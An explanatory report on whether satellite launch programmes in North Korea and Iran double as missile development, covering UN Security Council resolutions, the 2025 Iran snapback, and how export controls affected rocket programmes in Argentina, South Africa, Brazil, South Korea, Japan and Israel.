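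Other features also suggested that the rocket was a satellite launcher. Its upper stages had weak, long-burning engines, which suit a launcher better than a missile. According to North Korean state media, the satellite reached orbit nine minutes and 27 seconds after lift-off. An ICBM's engines usually stop within about five minutes. The rocket was some 30 metres tall and stood beside a fixed tower for days before launch, in view of foreign satellites, so an enemy would have had plenty of time to destroy it. Analysts such as the German engineer Markus Schiller therefore judged that its designers had built it to launch satellites and that it would make a poor weapon, although it could have threatened a city.

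The ICBMs that North Korea tested in 2017 belonged to a different rocket family from the Unha. North Korea launched the Hwasong-14 twice in July and the larger Hwasong-15 on 29 November, and trucks carried the missiles to their launch points. Their main engines resembled the Soviet RD-250 and burned more energetic storable propellants than the Unha's. Elleman thought that North Korea had obtained such engines illicitly from Ukraine or Russia, but the route and the extent of foreign help remain disputed.

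The Hwasong-15 rose to about 4,500 km and came down only 950 km away. To climb that high, a payload must leave the ground at about 7.2 km per second, the same speed it needs to reach a target 10,000 km away on the most efficient path. A steep climb also loses more speed to gravity than a normal flight. Outside experts therefore estimated that the missile could fly up to around 13,000 km with a light warhead.

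Although the 2017 missiles were not derived from the Unha, the space programme contributed to their development. In March 2017 North Korea used a test stand at the Sohae satellite launch site to test the engine that went into the Hwasong-14. The missiles may also have benefited from an engine programme presented as civilian. In September 2016 North Korea tested a powerful engine at Sohae and announced that it was for launching communications satellites into high orbits. Several analysts later concluded that this engine belonged to the same family as those on the 2017 missiles.

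### A military satellite and a divided Council

Since 2023 North Korea has openly described its satellites as military. It tried and failed to launch a reconnaissance satellite in May and August of that year. South Korea recovered parts of the first satellite from the sea and judged that it had no military use. On 21 November 2023 a third attempt put the Malligyong-1 into orbit. *North Korea's New Satellite* (Lewis and Stein, 2023) called it "a little rough around the edges" but added that every programme has to start somewhere. State media claimed that the satellite had photographed the White House and the Pentagon, though North Korea published none of the pictures at the time. North Korea raised the satellite's orbit in February 2024, so the satellite was at least partly working.

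Whether a satellite had a military purpose made little legal difference. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but permits spy satellites, and the Council's ban applied whatever the rocket carried. The new launcher, the Chollima-1, had more in common with North Korea's missiles than the Unha had. Analysts concluded from photographs that its first stage probably used engines from the same family as the recent ICBMs, so missile technology had apparently helped a launcher, rather than the reverse.

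North Korea's next rocket used propellants less suited to missiles. Its first stage exploded in flight on 27 May 2024, and North Korea blamed a new engine that burned liquid oxygen and petroleum. The sudden switch to unfamiliar propellants suggested Russian help. Putin had met Kim Jong Un at Russia's Vostochny spaceport in September 2023 and indicated that Russia would help North Korea build satellites. South Korea's intelligence service later told legislators that Russian experts had analysed North Korean launcher data before the successful launch that November. This does not prove who designed the new engine. If Russia did help, it encouraged the switch to these propellants, but it also violated the ban on cooperation that it had voted for in 2016.

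Russia had by then weakened the monitoring of such violations. Resolution 1874 had created a panel of experts to investigate breaches of the sanctions, and the Council had renewed its mandate every year. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, while 13 members voted in favour and China abstained. The panel had been looking into reports that North Korea was supplying arms to Russia for its war in Ukraine. Its mandate ended on 30 April, less than a month before the failed launch. The sanctions and launch ban have no expiry date and remain in force. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team that October, but it has no UN mandate, and Russia and China do not take part.

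North Korea continued to prepare for more launches. At a party congress in February 2026, it included improved reconnaissance satellites in a five-year defence plan, along with new ICBMs and anti-satellite weapons. *North Korea evacuates villages near key rocket site* (Shin, 2026) describes satellite images in which hundreds of buildings are gone from two villages near Sohae, probably to make room for the site's expansion. *North Korea seen refurbishing Sohae launch pad* (Herald Business) reported that workers repaved the coastal launch pad in mid-July and that no satellite launch had taken place since May 2024.

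North Korea was also working on missiles at the same time. The Straits Times' *North Korea fires unidentified projectile towards sea off its east coast* (2026) reported on 4 November what may have been the fourth missile test in a month. Hours earlier, Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister, had ruled out talks with Washington until it dropped what she called its hostile policy. According to Zwirko's *North Korea appears to have tested ICBM engine* (2026), North Korea appeared to test another long-range missile engine later that month.

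## Are Iran's satellite launches missile tests?

Iran's satellite launches test engines, staging and guidance that a long-range missile would also need, but they don't test a warhead's return through the atmosphere. The UN rules on these launches have changed several times. The Security Council banned them in 2010 and replaced the ban in 2015 with a weaker request, which Iran and Western governments read in opposite ways. The request lapsed in 2023. The old ban returned in September 2025, although Russia and China deny that it did.

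### Two families of launcher

The civilian Iranian Space Agency has used two liquid-fuel launchers, the Safir and the larger Simorgh, at a spaceport in Semnan province. The Safir's first stage came from the Shahab-3, Iran's version of the North Korean Nodong missile, and its second stage used technology from the R-27, a Soviet submarine missile. In February 2009 it put the 27 kg Omid into orbit, the first satellite Iran had launched itself. Three more followed by 2015. Binnie's *Trump confirms explosion on Iranian satellite launch pad* reports that a rocket exploded on the Safir's pad in August 2019 and that President Trump published a high-resolution satellite image of the damage. The Safir has not flown since.

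The Simorgh put nothing into orbit in its first several years of flights. It first succeeded in January 2024, when it carried one satellite of 32 kg and two of less than 10 kg each to at least 450 km, as TRT World's *Iran sends three satellites into space with Simorgh rocket amid tensions* reported. Iran says the rocket lifted about 300 kg that December, including a small stage for moving satellites to higher orbits.

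The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that controls Iran's strategic missiles, revealed its own space programme in 2020. Its Qased rocket has a liquid-fuel first stage from the Shahab-3 family and two solid-fuel upper stages, and lifts off from a mobile launcher. The Guards' newer Qaem-100 uses solid fuel in every stage. TRT World's *Iran launches satellite amid spike in regional tensions* describes its first success, in January 2024, when it took the Soraya satellite to about 750 km with a payload of 50 kg.

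| | Safir | Simorgh | Qased | Qaem-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Space agency | Space agency | Revolutionary Guards | Revolutionary Guards |
| Main stages | Two, liquid fuel | Two, liquid fuel | One liquid, two solid | Three, solid fuel |
| First satellite in orbit | February 2009 | January 2024 | April 2020 | January 2024 |
| Launches that reached orbit by the end of 2024 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
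| Heaviest announced payload | About 50 kg | About 300 kg | Very small satellites | About 60 kg |

The Guards' rockets worry analysts more, mainly because solid fuel suits a missile that has to fire at short notice. Their engineers also work for a missile force, so they can easily apply what they learn to its weapons. The Qased has a mobile launcher, but it is less suited to war than this might imply because its first stage still needs liquid propellants. Only the Qaem-100 has the full advantages of solid fuel.

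The line between the civilian and military families is also blurred. Iran's Defence Ministry, not the space agency, developed the Simorgh. The Zoljanah, another launcher outside the Guards' programme, has two large solid-fuel stages under a liquid-fuel one. France, Germany and the United Kingdom told the UN in their *Letter dated 18 February 2021* (2021) that its solid motors, 1.5 metres across, were the largest Iran had shown publicly. They wrote that one such motor could power a medium-range missile and that a stack of them could reach much further. A satellite launch can usually wait for a fixed pad, and the three governments also found it odd that Iran advertised mobile launchers for an "allegedly peaceful space programme".

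### From "capable" to "designed to be capable"

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1929 in June 2010 to put pressure on Iran over its nuclear programme. Peter Crail of the Arms Control Association noted that the resolution contained the Council's first ban on Iranian work on nuclear-capable ballistic missiles. The ban covered launches "using ballistic missile technology", the phrase the Council had adopted for North Korea a year earlier. Iran ignored the ban and put three satellites into orbit while it was in force.

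In July 2015 Iran and six powers agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231. When the deal took effect in January 2016, Resolution 1929 ended, and a missile clause in annex B of Resolution 2231 replaced its ban.

| | Resolution 1929 (2010) | Resolution 2231, annex B (2015) |
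|---|---|---|
| Force | Iran "shall not" undertake the activity | Iran "is called upon not to" undertake it |
| Missiles covered | "capable of delivering nuclear weapons" | "designed to be capable of delivering nuclear weapons" |
| Launches covered | "launches using ballistic missile technology" | "launches using such ballistic missile technology" |
| End date | None | 18 October 2023 at the latest |

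The change from "shall not" to "called upon" removed the clause's binding force. In Resolution 2231, the Council decided that states must comply with several paragraphs of annex B, but it only called on them to comply with this one. After Iran tested the Simorgh in July 2017, the United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom called the flight "inconsistent" with the resolution, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Compliance with UNSCR 2231*. They chose that wording because they could hardly call the flight a breach of a legal obligation. The limits on what other countries could sell to Iran's missile programme remained binding.

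The words "designed to be" in the 2015 text changed what the Council was asking Iran to avoid. Under the 2010 text, an official needed to know only how much a missile could carry and how far, whereas the 2015 text also required a judgment about what the missile was designed to do. Even when outsiders can measure a missile's range, a country can deny that it had a nuclear purpose.

In its *Letter dated 13 September 2021* (2021), Iran argued that the negotiators had started from the wording of Resolution 1929 and deliberately added "designed to be" to exclude missiles that Iran had designed for conventional warheads. The Europeans answered that the phrase referred to a missile's technical design, "regardless of claimed intent". They counted any missile that could carry a 500 kg payload 300 km, the MTCR's Category I threshold, as designed to be capable of carrying a nuclear weapon.

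The Europeans' test is easier to apply, but it makes the added words almost redundant, because a missile that can carry 500 kg over 300 km was usually designed to do so. The text of the resolution also favours Iran on this point. The next paragraph of annex B, on sales to Iran, relied on a technical list with a range threshold of 300 km, as the UN Secretary-General's *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2023) explains. The drafters could have referred to the same list in the missile clause but did not.

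Iran's reading has the opposite fault, because it makes compliance depend largely on what Iran says about its own intentions. A fairer test would use evidence of what the designers meant to build, and some exists for the Shahab-3. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reported information indicating that in 2002 and 2003 Iranian engineers had studied how to fit a nuclear payload into the missile's warhead section. This is better evidence of the missile's purpose than its range or Iran's denials, though it doesn't prove that Iran built the missile for nuclear use from the start.

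### Did the 2015 clause cover satellite launches?

Iran argued that the clause did not apply to satellite launchers because it didn't mention them. Iran also said that their technology was not identical to that of missiles designed for nuclear weapons, that it had not designed them to deliver such weapons, and that they could not do so. The last claim is wrong as a general statement about what a rocket can physically carry. The lack of any mention is also weak evidence, since the Council had already used "launches using ballistic missile technology" to cover North Korea's satellite launches. Iran was probably right about the launchers' purpose, but the clause also covered launches that used the technology of a prohibited missile.

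In support of Iran, the Russian Federation's *Letter dated 9 June 2020* (2020) quotes a UN panel of experts, which concluded in 2012 that the Safir "itself was not designed to carry a nuclear weapon". The same passage, which the letter also summarizes, traces the Safir to two nuclear-capable missiles, the Shahab-3 and the R-27. The panel's finding therefore supports Russia's position on the Safir's purpose, but not on the origins of its technology.

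The United States' *Identical letters dated 24 June 2022* (2022) conceded that launchers are not ballistic missiles. But the letters argued that launcher technology is "virtually identical to, and interchangeable with" that of Category I missiles, and that the Council had therefore called on Iran not to launch them. The Russian Federation's *Letter dated 13 July 2022* (2022) objected that on this logic "any spacefaring nation" could be accused of developing ways to deliver weapons of mass destruction. This is a fair objection to treating every launcher as evidence of a weapon, but it is weaker as a legal reply, because the Council had addressed the clause to Iran alone, after years of concern about Iran's nuclear work.

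The word "such" would have allowed a narrower argument, based on a strict reading of the clause. The older Safir and Qased launchers reused stages from the Shahab-3 family. If the Shahab-3 was a missile of the prohibited kind, launching either rocket used "such" technology, whatever Iran meant to do with the satellite. The case was harder to make against the Qaem-100, the launcher that worried analysts most, because Iran had not first shown its large solid motor in a known nuclear-capable missile.

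The Security Council never settled the dispute. Iran cited nine UN documents showing no consensus among members on whether the clause covered its launches. The dispute last arose over a Qased launched on 27 September 2023, three weeks before the clause expired. The Europeans and Israel complained, Iran and Russia rejected the complaint, and the UN Secretary-General reported both positions without ruling on them.

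### How close is Iran to an ICBM?

In 2018 the US intelligence agencies wrote that Iran's launcher work "could" shorten its path to an ICBM. By 2023 they had dropped the qualification and wrote that the work "shortens the timeline", as TRT World reported. The technical case is reasonable, because each launch lets engineers compare their calculations with a real flight. According to a letter to the Security Council about the Simorgh, which Iran Watch published, these "empirical results" could improve a long-range missile. But the agencies did not publicly estimate how much time Iran would save, and they described what would happen if Iran decided to build an ICBM, without saying that it had decided to.

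In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, published a chart of missile threats to the United States to explain the case for Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system. The chart listed no Iranian ICBMs in 2025 and projected 60 by 2035. According to an accompanying note, Iran could use its satellite launchers to develop a militarily viable ICBM by 2035 "should Tehran decide to pursue the capability".

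The figure of 60 is therefore a projection of what Iran could build, and the DIA gave no probability that Iran would try. The date also suggests that a country with satellite launchers still has much work to do to develop a usable missile. Iran had been putting satellites into orbit for 16 years when the agency estimated that it could take up to ten more years to develop one.

Elleman and Fitzpatrick argued in 2018 that Iran had no ICBM programme, partly because the Simorgh's weak upper stage suited satellites better than warheads. Iran's leader had also limited its missiles' range to about 2,000 km, enough to reach Israel but not most of Europe. In 2010 the Pentagon told Congress that Iran could probably develop and test an ICBM by 2015 if it had enough foreign help. Iran did not openly test one by then or in the following decade. This is a reason to treat the date of 2035 cautiously, though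 it doesn't prove the 2010 forecast wrong, because that forecast depended on foreign help.

No launcher that Iran has flown combines a heavy payload with a practical military design. The Simorgh has lifted about 300 kg to orbit. At a missile's lower speed, a modified Simorgh might carry a nuclear warhead between continents, but Iran would have to prepare it in the open. The Qaem-100 would be more practical as a weapon, but its heaviest announced satellite weighed about 60 kg. Even if it could carry five times as much on a missile's path, that would be 300 kg, less than the 500 kg that France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave in their 2021 letter as the recognized minimum weight of a nuclear warhead.

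In Mehr News' *İran’dan "Kaim-120", "Simurg" ve "Kuknus" uydu taşıyıcı roketleri hakkında yeni ayrıntılar*, Hassan Salariyeh, the head of the space agency, described two more rockets in the Qaem family. The agency was developing the Qaem-105 with the Guards, and the Qaem-120 would carry heavier payloads and might even send them towards orbits 36,000 km up. A rocket that could do that would have enough energy for an ICBM, and it would use solid fuel, which armed forces prefer for missiles. It would still need a re-entry vehicle and missile flight tests. The Qaem-120 therefore matters more to estimates of an Iranian ICBM than further flights of the Simorgh, the rocket American officials usually name.

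Iran may also have conducted a test unrelated to satellites. After an unannounced launch from Semnan on 18 September 2025, an Iranian legislator said on television that the country had tested a missile of intercontinental range. The government did not confirm this, and a legislator is not a reliable source on a secret test. Salariyeh later said that most of that year's launches had been for developing technology, and he named the Qased, the Simorgh and a third rocket that was probably the Zoljanah. The September flight could have been one of these. Launches without a declared satellite are harder for outsiders to assess, because they can't check whether a promised satellite reached orbit.

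### The return of the 2010 ban

The missile clause expired on 18 October 2023, and for almost two years no UN text restricted Iran's satellite launches. The Simorgh and the Qaem-100 each reached orbit twice in that period. The rest of Resolution 2231 remained in force, including the "snapback", a procedure for restoring the old sanctions if Iran broke the nuclear deal.

The drafters had designed the snapback so that Russia and China could not block it. Any party to the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was a serious breach by Iran. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief, and any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that vote.

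France, Germany and the United Kingdom began the snapback procedure on 28 August 2025. Three weeks later, only four of the Council's 15 members voted to continue the sanctions relief. On 26 September the Council also rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the decision by six months. The sanctions returned two days later, along with Resolution 1929. Before these events, the Washington Institute had explained that a snapback would again restrict missiles "capable of delivering nuclear weapons", this time indefinitely. The snapback therefore replaced the argument about what Iran's designers intended with the older test of capability, and turned a request ("called upon") into a prohibition ("shall not").

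Russia and China rejected the result. They argued that the Europeans' complaint had no legal effect because the Europeans had broken their own commitments under the deal and skipped its procedure for settling disputes. In October 2025 they joined Iran in declaring that Resolution 2231 had expired on schedule. They had grounds to call the outcome unfair, since the United States had left the deal in 2018 and Iran had lost much of the trade it expected. But the Europeans had the stronger case on procedure. Resolution 2231 required only that a party believe Iran was in serious breach, and by 2023 Iran had more than 20 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed.

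If the snapback was valid, Iran is not allowed to launch satellites on its own rockets. But two veto-holding members of the Security Council regard the ban as void, so the Council is unlikely to punish a launch. Iran can also use foreign rockets, as it did in December 2025, when Russia put three Iranian satellites into orbit. Resolution 1929 doesn't clearly forbid this. The resolution bars states from giving Iran technology or technical help for its own missile work, but it has no ban as broad as the one on launch cooperation with North Korea.

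### Bombed factories and new launch plans

Israel attacked the Guards' launch and test site at Shahroud in October 2024, according to AP's *Satellite photos show Israeli strike likely hit important Iran Revolutionary Guard missile*, and again in June 2025. In early 2026 Israel and the United States went to war with Iran and bombed much more of the space programme. Einhorn's *US, Israeli war airstrikes cripple Iranian rocket, satellite programmes* lists the space agency's main research centre, the Guards' space command and a rocket assembly and test site among the targets. Jim Lamson, a researcher at King's College London, told Einhorn that the organizations that develop Iran's launchers also produce its missiles, often in the same places. An attack on the missile industry was therefore bound to damage the space programme too.

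The strikes did the most damage to solid-fuel production. Iran had three known sites for making solid rocket motors, Khojir, Parchin and Shahroud, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Always Be Casting*. Ley (2026), in *Iran’s Missile Infrastructure Severely Strained After Weeks of Strikes*, used satellite images to identify four damaged propellant plants, including all three of these sites. The strikes hit nearly every building at Shahroud, according to an analysis by the missile researcher Sam Lair reported in Militarnyi's *Iran Loses Solid-Fuel Rocket Engine Production in Shahrud, Satellite Images Confirm*. Until Iran replaces this capacity, the Guards will have few motors to divide between their satellite launchers and their solid-fuel missiles. The images can't show how much equipment Iran had moved beforehand, or how many of its engineers survived.

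Iranian officials have continued to announce launches. In June 2026 Press TV's *Iran's orbital game-changer* (2026) gave early 2027 as the start date for a constellation of 24 small communications satellites. The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian Space Agency head announces ongoing development in satellites, data* reported in July that Salariyeh expected a new launch site at Chabahar, on the south-eastern coast, to open within months. In November he said in Tehran Times' *Iran building 35 new satellites as space program accelerates* that Iran was building more than 35 satellites. These are statements of intent by the official responsible for the programme, and a damaged country can build a satellite much more easily than the rocket to launch it.

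The Guards were rebuilding too. On 21 November 2026 they showed reporters an underground missile base, and General Majid Mousavi, who commands their aerospace force, claimed they had moved missile and drone production lines into such complexes. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Iran : un nouveau lance-missiles dévoilé* (2026) adds that President Trump had said twelve days earlier that the United States was ready to resume its strikes "if necessary". If Mousavi's claim is true and the Guards make launcher motors in the same tunnels, foreign analysts, who counted motors from space at Shahroud, will find it harder to count these.

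## Did export controls stop or slow anyone?

Export controls slowed several rocket programmes but seldom stopped one on their own. Argentina and South Africa gave up their rockets in the early 1990s, when both needed money and wanted better relations with Washington. Brazil kept its satellite launcher but never reached orbit with it, partly because of the controls and partly because of poor funding and management. The countries that most wanted missiles, such as North Korea and Iran, found suppliers outside the MTCR. Close American allies met much less resistance, even when their rockets were more powerful than the ones Washington was trying to stop.

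### Argentina's Condor II

In 1979 the Argentine air force began serious work on the Condor I, a single-stage missile meant to carry 400 kg about 150 km. After Argentina lost the Falklands War to Britain in 1982, the air force wanted a missile that could reach the islands from the mainland. It designed the Condor II to carry 500 kg over 1,000 km. According to NTI, Iraq agreed to pay just over three-quarters of the cost, or more than $3 billion, and Egypt acted as go-between. Some 20 firms and more than 150 West European engineers contributed. By 1990 Argentina had a factory near Córdoba and had built five prototypes.

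By then the project was running out of money. Iraq stopped paying in 1989, soon after its war with Iran ended. Mistry, whose figures NTI cites, estimated that Argentina would have to spend at least $6.6 billion to continue alone. Argentina already owed $60 billion abroad, had fallen $2.2 billion behind on its payments and had inflation of 40 per cent a month.

The network of suppliers was also breaking up. Several of the main firms were in France, Italy and West Germany, all founders of the MTCR, but NTI writes only that the regime "in theory" should have fragmented the network. An American criminal case did more visible damage. In 1988 US authorities charged Abdelkader Helmy, an Egyptian-born scientist, with conspiring to export missile materials for the Condor II. He later pleaded guilty to illegally exporting 436 pounds (198 kg) of carbon fabric for rocket nozzles. Egypt's president dismissed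 his defence minister over the smuggling, and Egypt left the project in 1989. National export law and its enforcement deserve much of the credit, because the investigation had begun in 1986, before the MTCR existed.

Washington also pressed Argentina directly. In September 1989 American officials told the new president, Carlos Menem, that his country risked losing US credits if the Condor program continued. A year later he told President Bush that he had shut it down, and the Condor II never flew. In return, a February 1993 agreement authorized sales of advanced computers, nuclear technology and aircraft guidance systems to Argentina. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Argentina Abolishes Missile Program With Iraq* (1993), hard-line air force officers held back parts, including two guidance systems and three computers, which the government did not ship out until September 1993. Argentina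 joined the MTCR the same year.

Debt would probably have ended the Condor II even without American pressure, but Argentina could still have had a working factory and motors to sell. It had already exported 14 rocket engines to Egypt, and a Buenos Aires newspaper reported that UN inspectors found Condor engines in Iraq. American pressure therefore mattered most after the cancellation, because without it Argentina would probably have kept more of what it had built.

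### South Africa's launcher

South Africa's RSA-3 was a three-stage satellite launcher that grew out of a missile programme. NTI's *South Africa Missile Overview* reports that its first two stages used the same solid motor as Israel's Shavit launcher, and that Israel had given South Africa the designs and the ability to build large motors. The UN had imposed a mandatory arms embargo on South Africa in 1977, but it achieved little here because one capable supplier, Israel, ignored it. In July 1989 South Africa fired a rocket about 1,450 km out to sea and announced that it had tested a "booster". US intelligence officials thought its exhaust plume looked strikingly like that of Israel's Jericho-2 missile.

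Within two years the rocket had lost much of its military purpose. South Africa gave up its small nuclear arsenal and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. The Wisconsin Project's *South Africa's Nuclear Autopsy* points out that long-range missiles made little sense without nuclear warheads.

In September 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on South Africa for importing Israeli missile technology. Henry Sokolski, a Pentagon official who helped negotiate what followed, writes in *Ending South Africa's Rocket Program* (1993) that the sanctions hardly added to the existing American embargo, but that President F. W. de Klerk telephoned President Bush within 48 hours to protest. A senior State Department official then offered to lift the sanctions if South Africa built only peaceful launchers and accepted inspections.

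Sokolski got that offer withdrawn. He argued that engineers could reprogram a launcher to attack a target within hours, so inspectors would discover the change too late. The claim would be exaggerated for most launchers, but it was more reasonable for one derived from missiles.

The Americans instead tried to convince South Africa that its launcher would never be profitable. A study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, had found the satellite-launch market too small for a newcomer to make money. At a dinner in Cape Town, Foreign Minister Pik Botha asked what his country would get for giving up the rocket. Sokolski offered him "up to a billion dollars and over 1,000 highly trained aerospace engineers", meaning the money and people South Africa was already devoting to the rocket. The government agreed to end the subsidy, and the project's directors spent a year looking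 for European customers with almost no success. Officials at the International Monetary Fund also warned that they would find it hard to approve new loans if the funding continued. On 30 June 1993 South Africa announced the end of the programme.

Sokolski's account calls for some caution because he is describing his own success. NTI's *South Africa Missile Chronology* reports that Botha publicly gave commercial reasons, while Western diplomats told reporters that American pressure had decided the matter. These explanations overlap, since a threat to a country's loans is both commercial and political. The diplomats added that Washington did not want the technology to pass to a future government of the African National Congress, which had friends in Libya and Cuba.

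South Africa then destroyed its ability to make large rockets. Contractors destroyed a large X-ray machine and filled in the pits where they had cast solid motors. They retrieved drawings from subcontractors, one of which returned "two or three cabinets full of technical files". The State Department committed $500,000 to help demolish a test site. Expertise was harder to remove. In 1994, 16 scientists threatened to reveal weapons secrets in a dispute over $1 million in unemployment benefits, and American officials worried that rocket engineers were offering their services in the Middle East.

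### Brazil's unfinished launcher

South Africa joined the MTCR in September 1995. Brazil joined a month later but, unlike South Africa, kept its satellite launcher, the VLS. Both countries' rockets burned solid fuel, and the Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Rockets and Missiles* (2000) judged that a successful VLS could become an intercontinental missile, so the rockets themselves don't explain the difference. South Africa's nuclear past may have made Washington stricter, though by then inspectors had examined its nuclear plants. Bowen's *Brazil's Accession to the MTCR* (1996) explains that Brazil had also begun changing its policies in early 1994 to address concern about missiles.

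Brazil had planned to fly the VLS in about 1985. The MTCR began only in April 1987, so it can't explain why the rocket missed that date. Flight International, an aviation magazine, still blamed the delay largely on the MTCR and reported that Brazil joined in order to buy technology, particularly guidance systems. In a cable to its embassy in Washington, the Brazilian Foreign Ministry (1990) blamed shortages of money and staff during the 1980s as well as the MTCR's restrictions.

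The restrictions hindered the project. Its manager, Colonel Thiago Ribeiro, wanted to import a complete guidance platform, but the United States refused to allow it. Furniss quotes him as saying that his team had to buy some parts on the black market. Ribeiro said it also bought technology from Russia, France, Italy and Germany, and even parts from the United States "despite the embargo". He claimed that Brazil had mastered guidance by then. If he was right, the controls delayed the work and forced his engineers to buy components separately, but didn't prevent them from finishing it.

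Membership did not make the VLS succeed. On its first flight, in 1997, one of four solid-fuel boosters failed to ignite, and the second flight failed in 1999. On 22 August 2003 an electrical fault lit a motor during launch preparations and killed 21 people. The defence ministry's inquiry blamed poor funding and lax management, Flight International reported. Some technicians hadn't known that colleagues had installed igniters in the motors the day before. Export controls may have made the programme poorer and slower, but they don't explain why those technicians didn't know about the igniters. In 2012 engineers were still fitting a mock-up to a new launch tower, according to *VLS-1 Satellite Launch Vehicle*, the official history by the IAE, the institute that developed the rocket. Brazil later abandoned the VLS, which never reached orbit.

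### South Korea's negotiated limits

South Korea tested a ballistic missile in 1978, and the next year it agreed with the United States to keep the range of any missiles it built below 180 km. It had good reason to agree, because it depended on American troops for protection and on American technology for its weapons.

| Year | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1979 | Missile range limited to 180 km |
| 2001 | Range raised to 300 km as South Korea joined the MTCR |
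| 2012 | Range raised to 800 km with a 500 kg payload |
| 2017 | Payload limit removed |
| 2020 | Limits on solid-fuel satellite launchers removed |
| 2021 | All remaining limits ended |

The Arms Control Association notes that the 2012 change let South Korea target all of North Korea. That was the main reason for loosening the limits. As the North's missiles and nuclear weapons improved, Washington found it harder to justify restrictions on an ally within their range.

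The restrictions also affected space rockets. Sokolski writes that in 1990 and 1991 the United States used much the same approach with South Korea and Taiwan as with South Africa, and that both suspended their launcher projects. South Korea soon asked Washington to release it from its promise. It was later free to develop liquid-fuel launchers, but until 2020 its solid-fuel launchers were limited to a total impulse of 1 million pound-seconds, or about 4.4 million newton-seconds. That allows about 1.6 tonnes of propellant at an exhaust speed of 2.8 km per second. By comparison, the first stage of India's first satellite launcher had a nine-tonne motor.

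In December 2023, less than three and a half years after the limit on its solid-fuel space rockets ended, South Korea put a satellite into orbit on its own mainly solid-fuel rocket. That speed suggests the limit had held the country back more than any lack of skill. The limit kept large solid motors out of the space programme, but it did little to stop South Korea learning a technology with military uses, because the country already made such motors for its missiles.

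### Japan and Israel

Japan's record shows that the response depended heavily on who was building the rocket. Its M-V launcher, which flew from 1997 to 2006, burned solid fuel in its main stages and weighed about 140 tonnes. It could put about 1.8 tonnes into low orbit, roughly nine times the VLS's intended payload. In 2003 an M-V launched a spacecraft whose capsule later returned to Earth at about 12 km per second, faster than any ICBM warhead. Japan therefore had experience with both large solid motors and re-entry.

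Few governments treated this as a missile programme. Hayes listed Japan among the states that would have both the technology and the money for long-range missiles by 2010, but left it off his worst-case list of states that might acquire them. The MTCR, which covers only exports, didn't forbid the M-V. The United States had also helped Japan with liquid-fuel launchers under a 1969 agreement that required Japan to use them peacefully.

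There were good reasons to trust Japan. It had no nuclear weapons, allowed international inspectors into its nuclear plants, relied on the United States for defence and had no long-range missile programme that could use the motors.

Israel met few of those conditions, yet the United States treated it leniently too. Israel had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and was widely believed to have nuclear weapons. Most accounts trace its Shavit launcher, which first put a satellite into orbit in 1988, to the Jericho-2 missile. Hayes classed Israel as a "hard core" proliferator, alongside Iran and North Korea. But the Wisconsin Project reports that when Washington penalized Armscor, South Africa's state arms company, for its joint missile work with Israel, President Bush declined to punish Israel.

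Non-proliferation concerns can explain the difference between Japan and South Africa, but not why the United States punished the buyer of Israeli missile technology and spared the seller. The US alliance with Israel is the more likely reason. The controls also came too late to stop Israel's missile programme, which began with French help in the 1960s.

### Did the MTCR work overall?

According to CSIS, the Pentagon officials who set the MTCR's thresholds wanted to ban exports of complete missiles and factories so that a buyer would have to assemble its missiles from "smaller bits and pieces". They expected this to be difficult but not impossible. By that modest standard, the evidence for the regime is fairly good. Brazil had to buy its guidance equipment piece by piece, and Argentina was still struggling with guidance when the Condor II program ended.

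Karako, the CSIS missile specialist, concluded that the MTCR raised costs, slowed programmes and, in a few cases, helped reverse them. His judgment deserves some weight because he now wants the regime loosened. The Arms Control Association reports that the controls hampered missile work in Libya and Syria, and that Poland and the Czech Republic destroyed ballistic missiles partly to improve their chances of joining the regime.

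American intelligence agencies reached a similar conclusion in a 1995 estimate, predicting that the MTCR would "continue to serve as a substantial barrier" to countries seeking missiles (quoted in Bowen 1997). They also forecast that before 2010 no new country would develop a missile able to reach the mainland United States. The General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress, questioned the assumptions behind the estimate. The forecast seems to have held, since North Korea didn't test an ICBM until 2017, but that doesn't prove that the MTCR caused the delay.

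The strongest evidence against the MTCR is that several countries built missiles anyway. India, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all deployed missiles with ranges above 1,000 km, and the Arms Control Association notes that all four had some foreign help. China was a key contributor to Pakistan's programme, and North Korea sold missiles to both Pakistan and Iran. Neither China nor North Korea belonged to the MTCR, so they were not bound by its members' promise not to undercut one another. Iran later supplied missile production equipment to Syria. *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, 2022) found that missiles and launcher technology had spread to more states and to armed groups since 1987.

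Karako also argues that export refusals encouraged Turkey, South Korea and Israel to build up their own drone and missile industries. His clearest example is the Turkish drones that Ukraine was flying when Russia invaded in 2022. Drones are easier to build than satellite launchers, so this evidence doesn't fully apply to rockets. But export controls give a determined customer a reason to invest in its own factories, and that customer may later become a seller.

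The successes and failures of export controls differ mostly in how badly the government wanted missiles. Hayes described Argentina, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan as "ambivalent", meaning that they might hold back if others met their security concerns. Defenders of the MTCR most often cite these countries as successes. Hayes put Iran, Pakistan and North Korea in a "hard core" group, and all three kept developing missiles. He classified the countries when Argentina and South Africa had already started to give way, so his grouping was partly hindsight. Even so, it suggests that controls worked best on governments that had other ways to feel secure and something to gain from cooperation.

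### Why the cause is hard to establish

Most of the successes came between 1989 and 1995, when many other things changed. The Cold War ended, and so did the Soviet and Cuban involvement in southern Africa that had helped justify South Africa's weapons. Argentina's civilian governments wanted to restrain the armed forces and were settling their rivalry with Brazil. Debt made expensive rockets harder to justify everywhere. Karako counts Iraq as another success, but the Gulf War of 1991 and the UN inspectors who followed did far more to disarm it than export controls.

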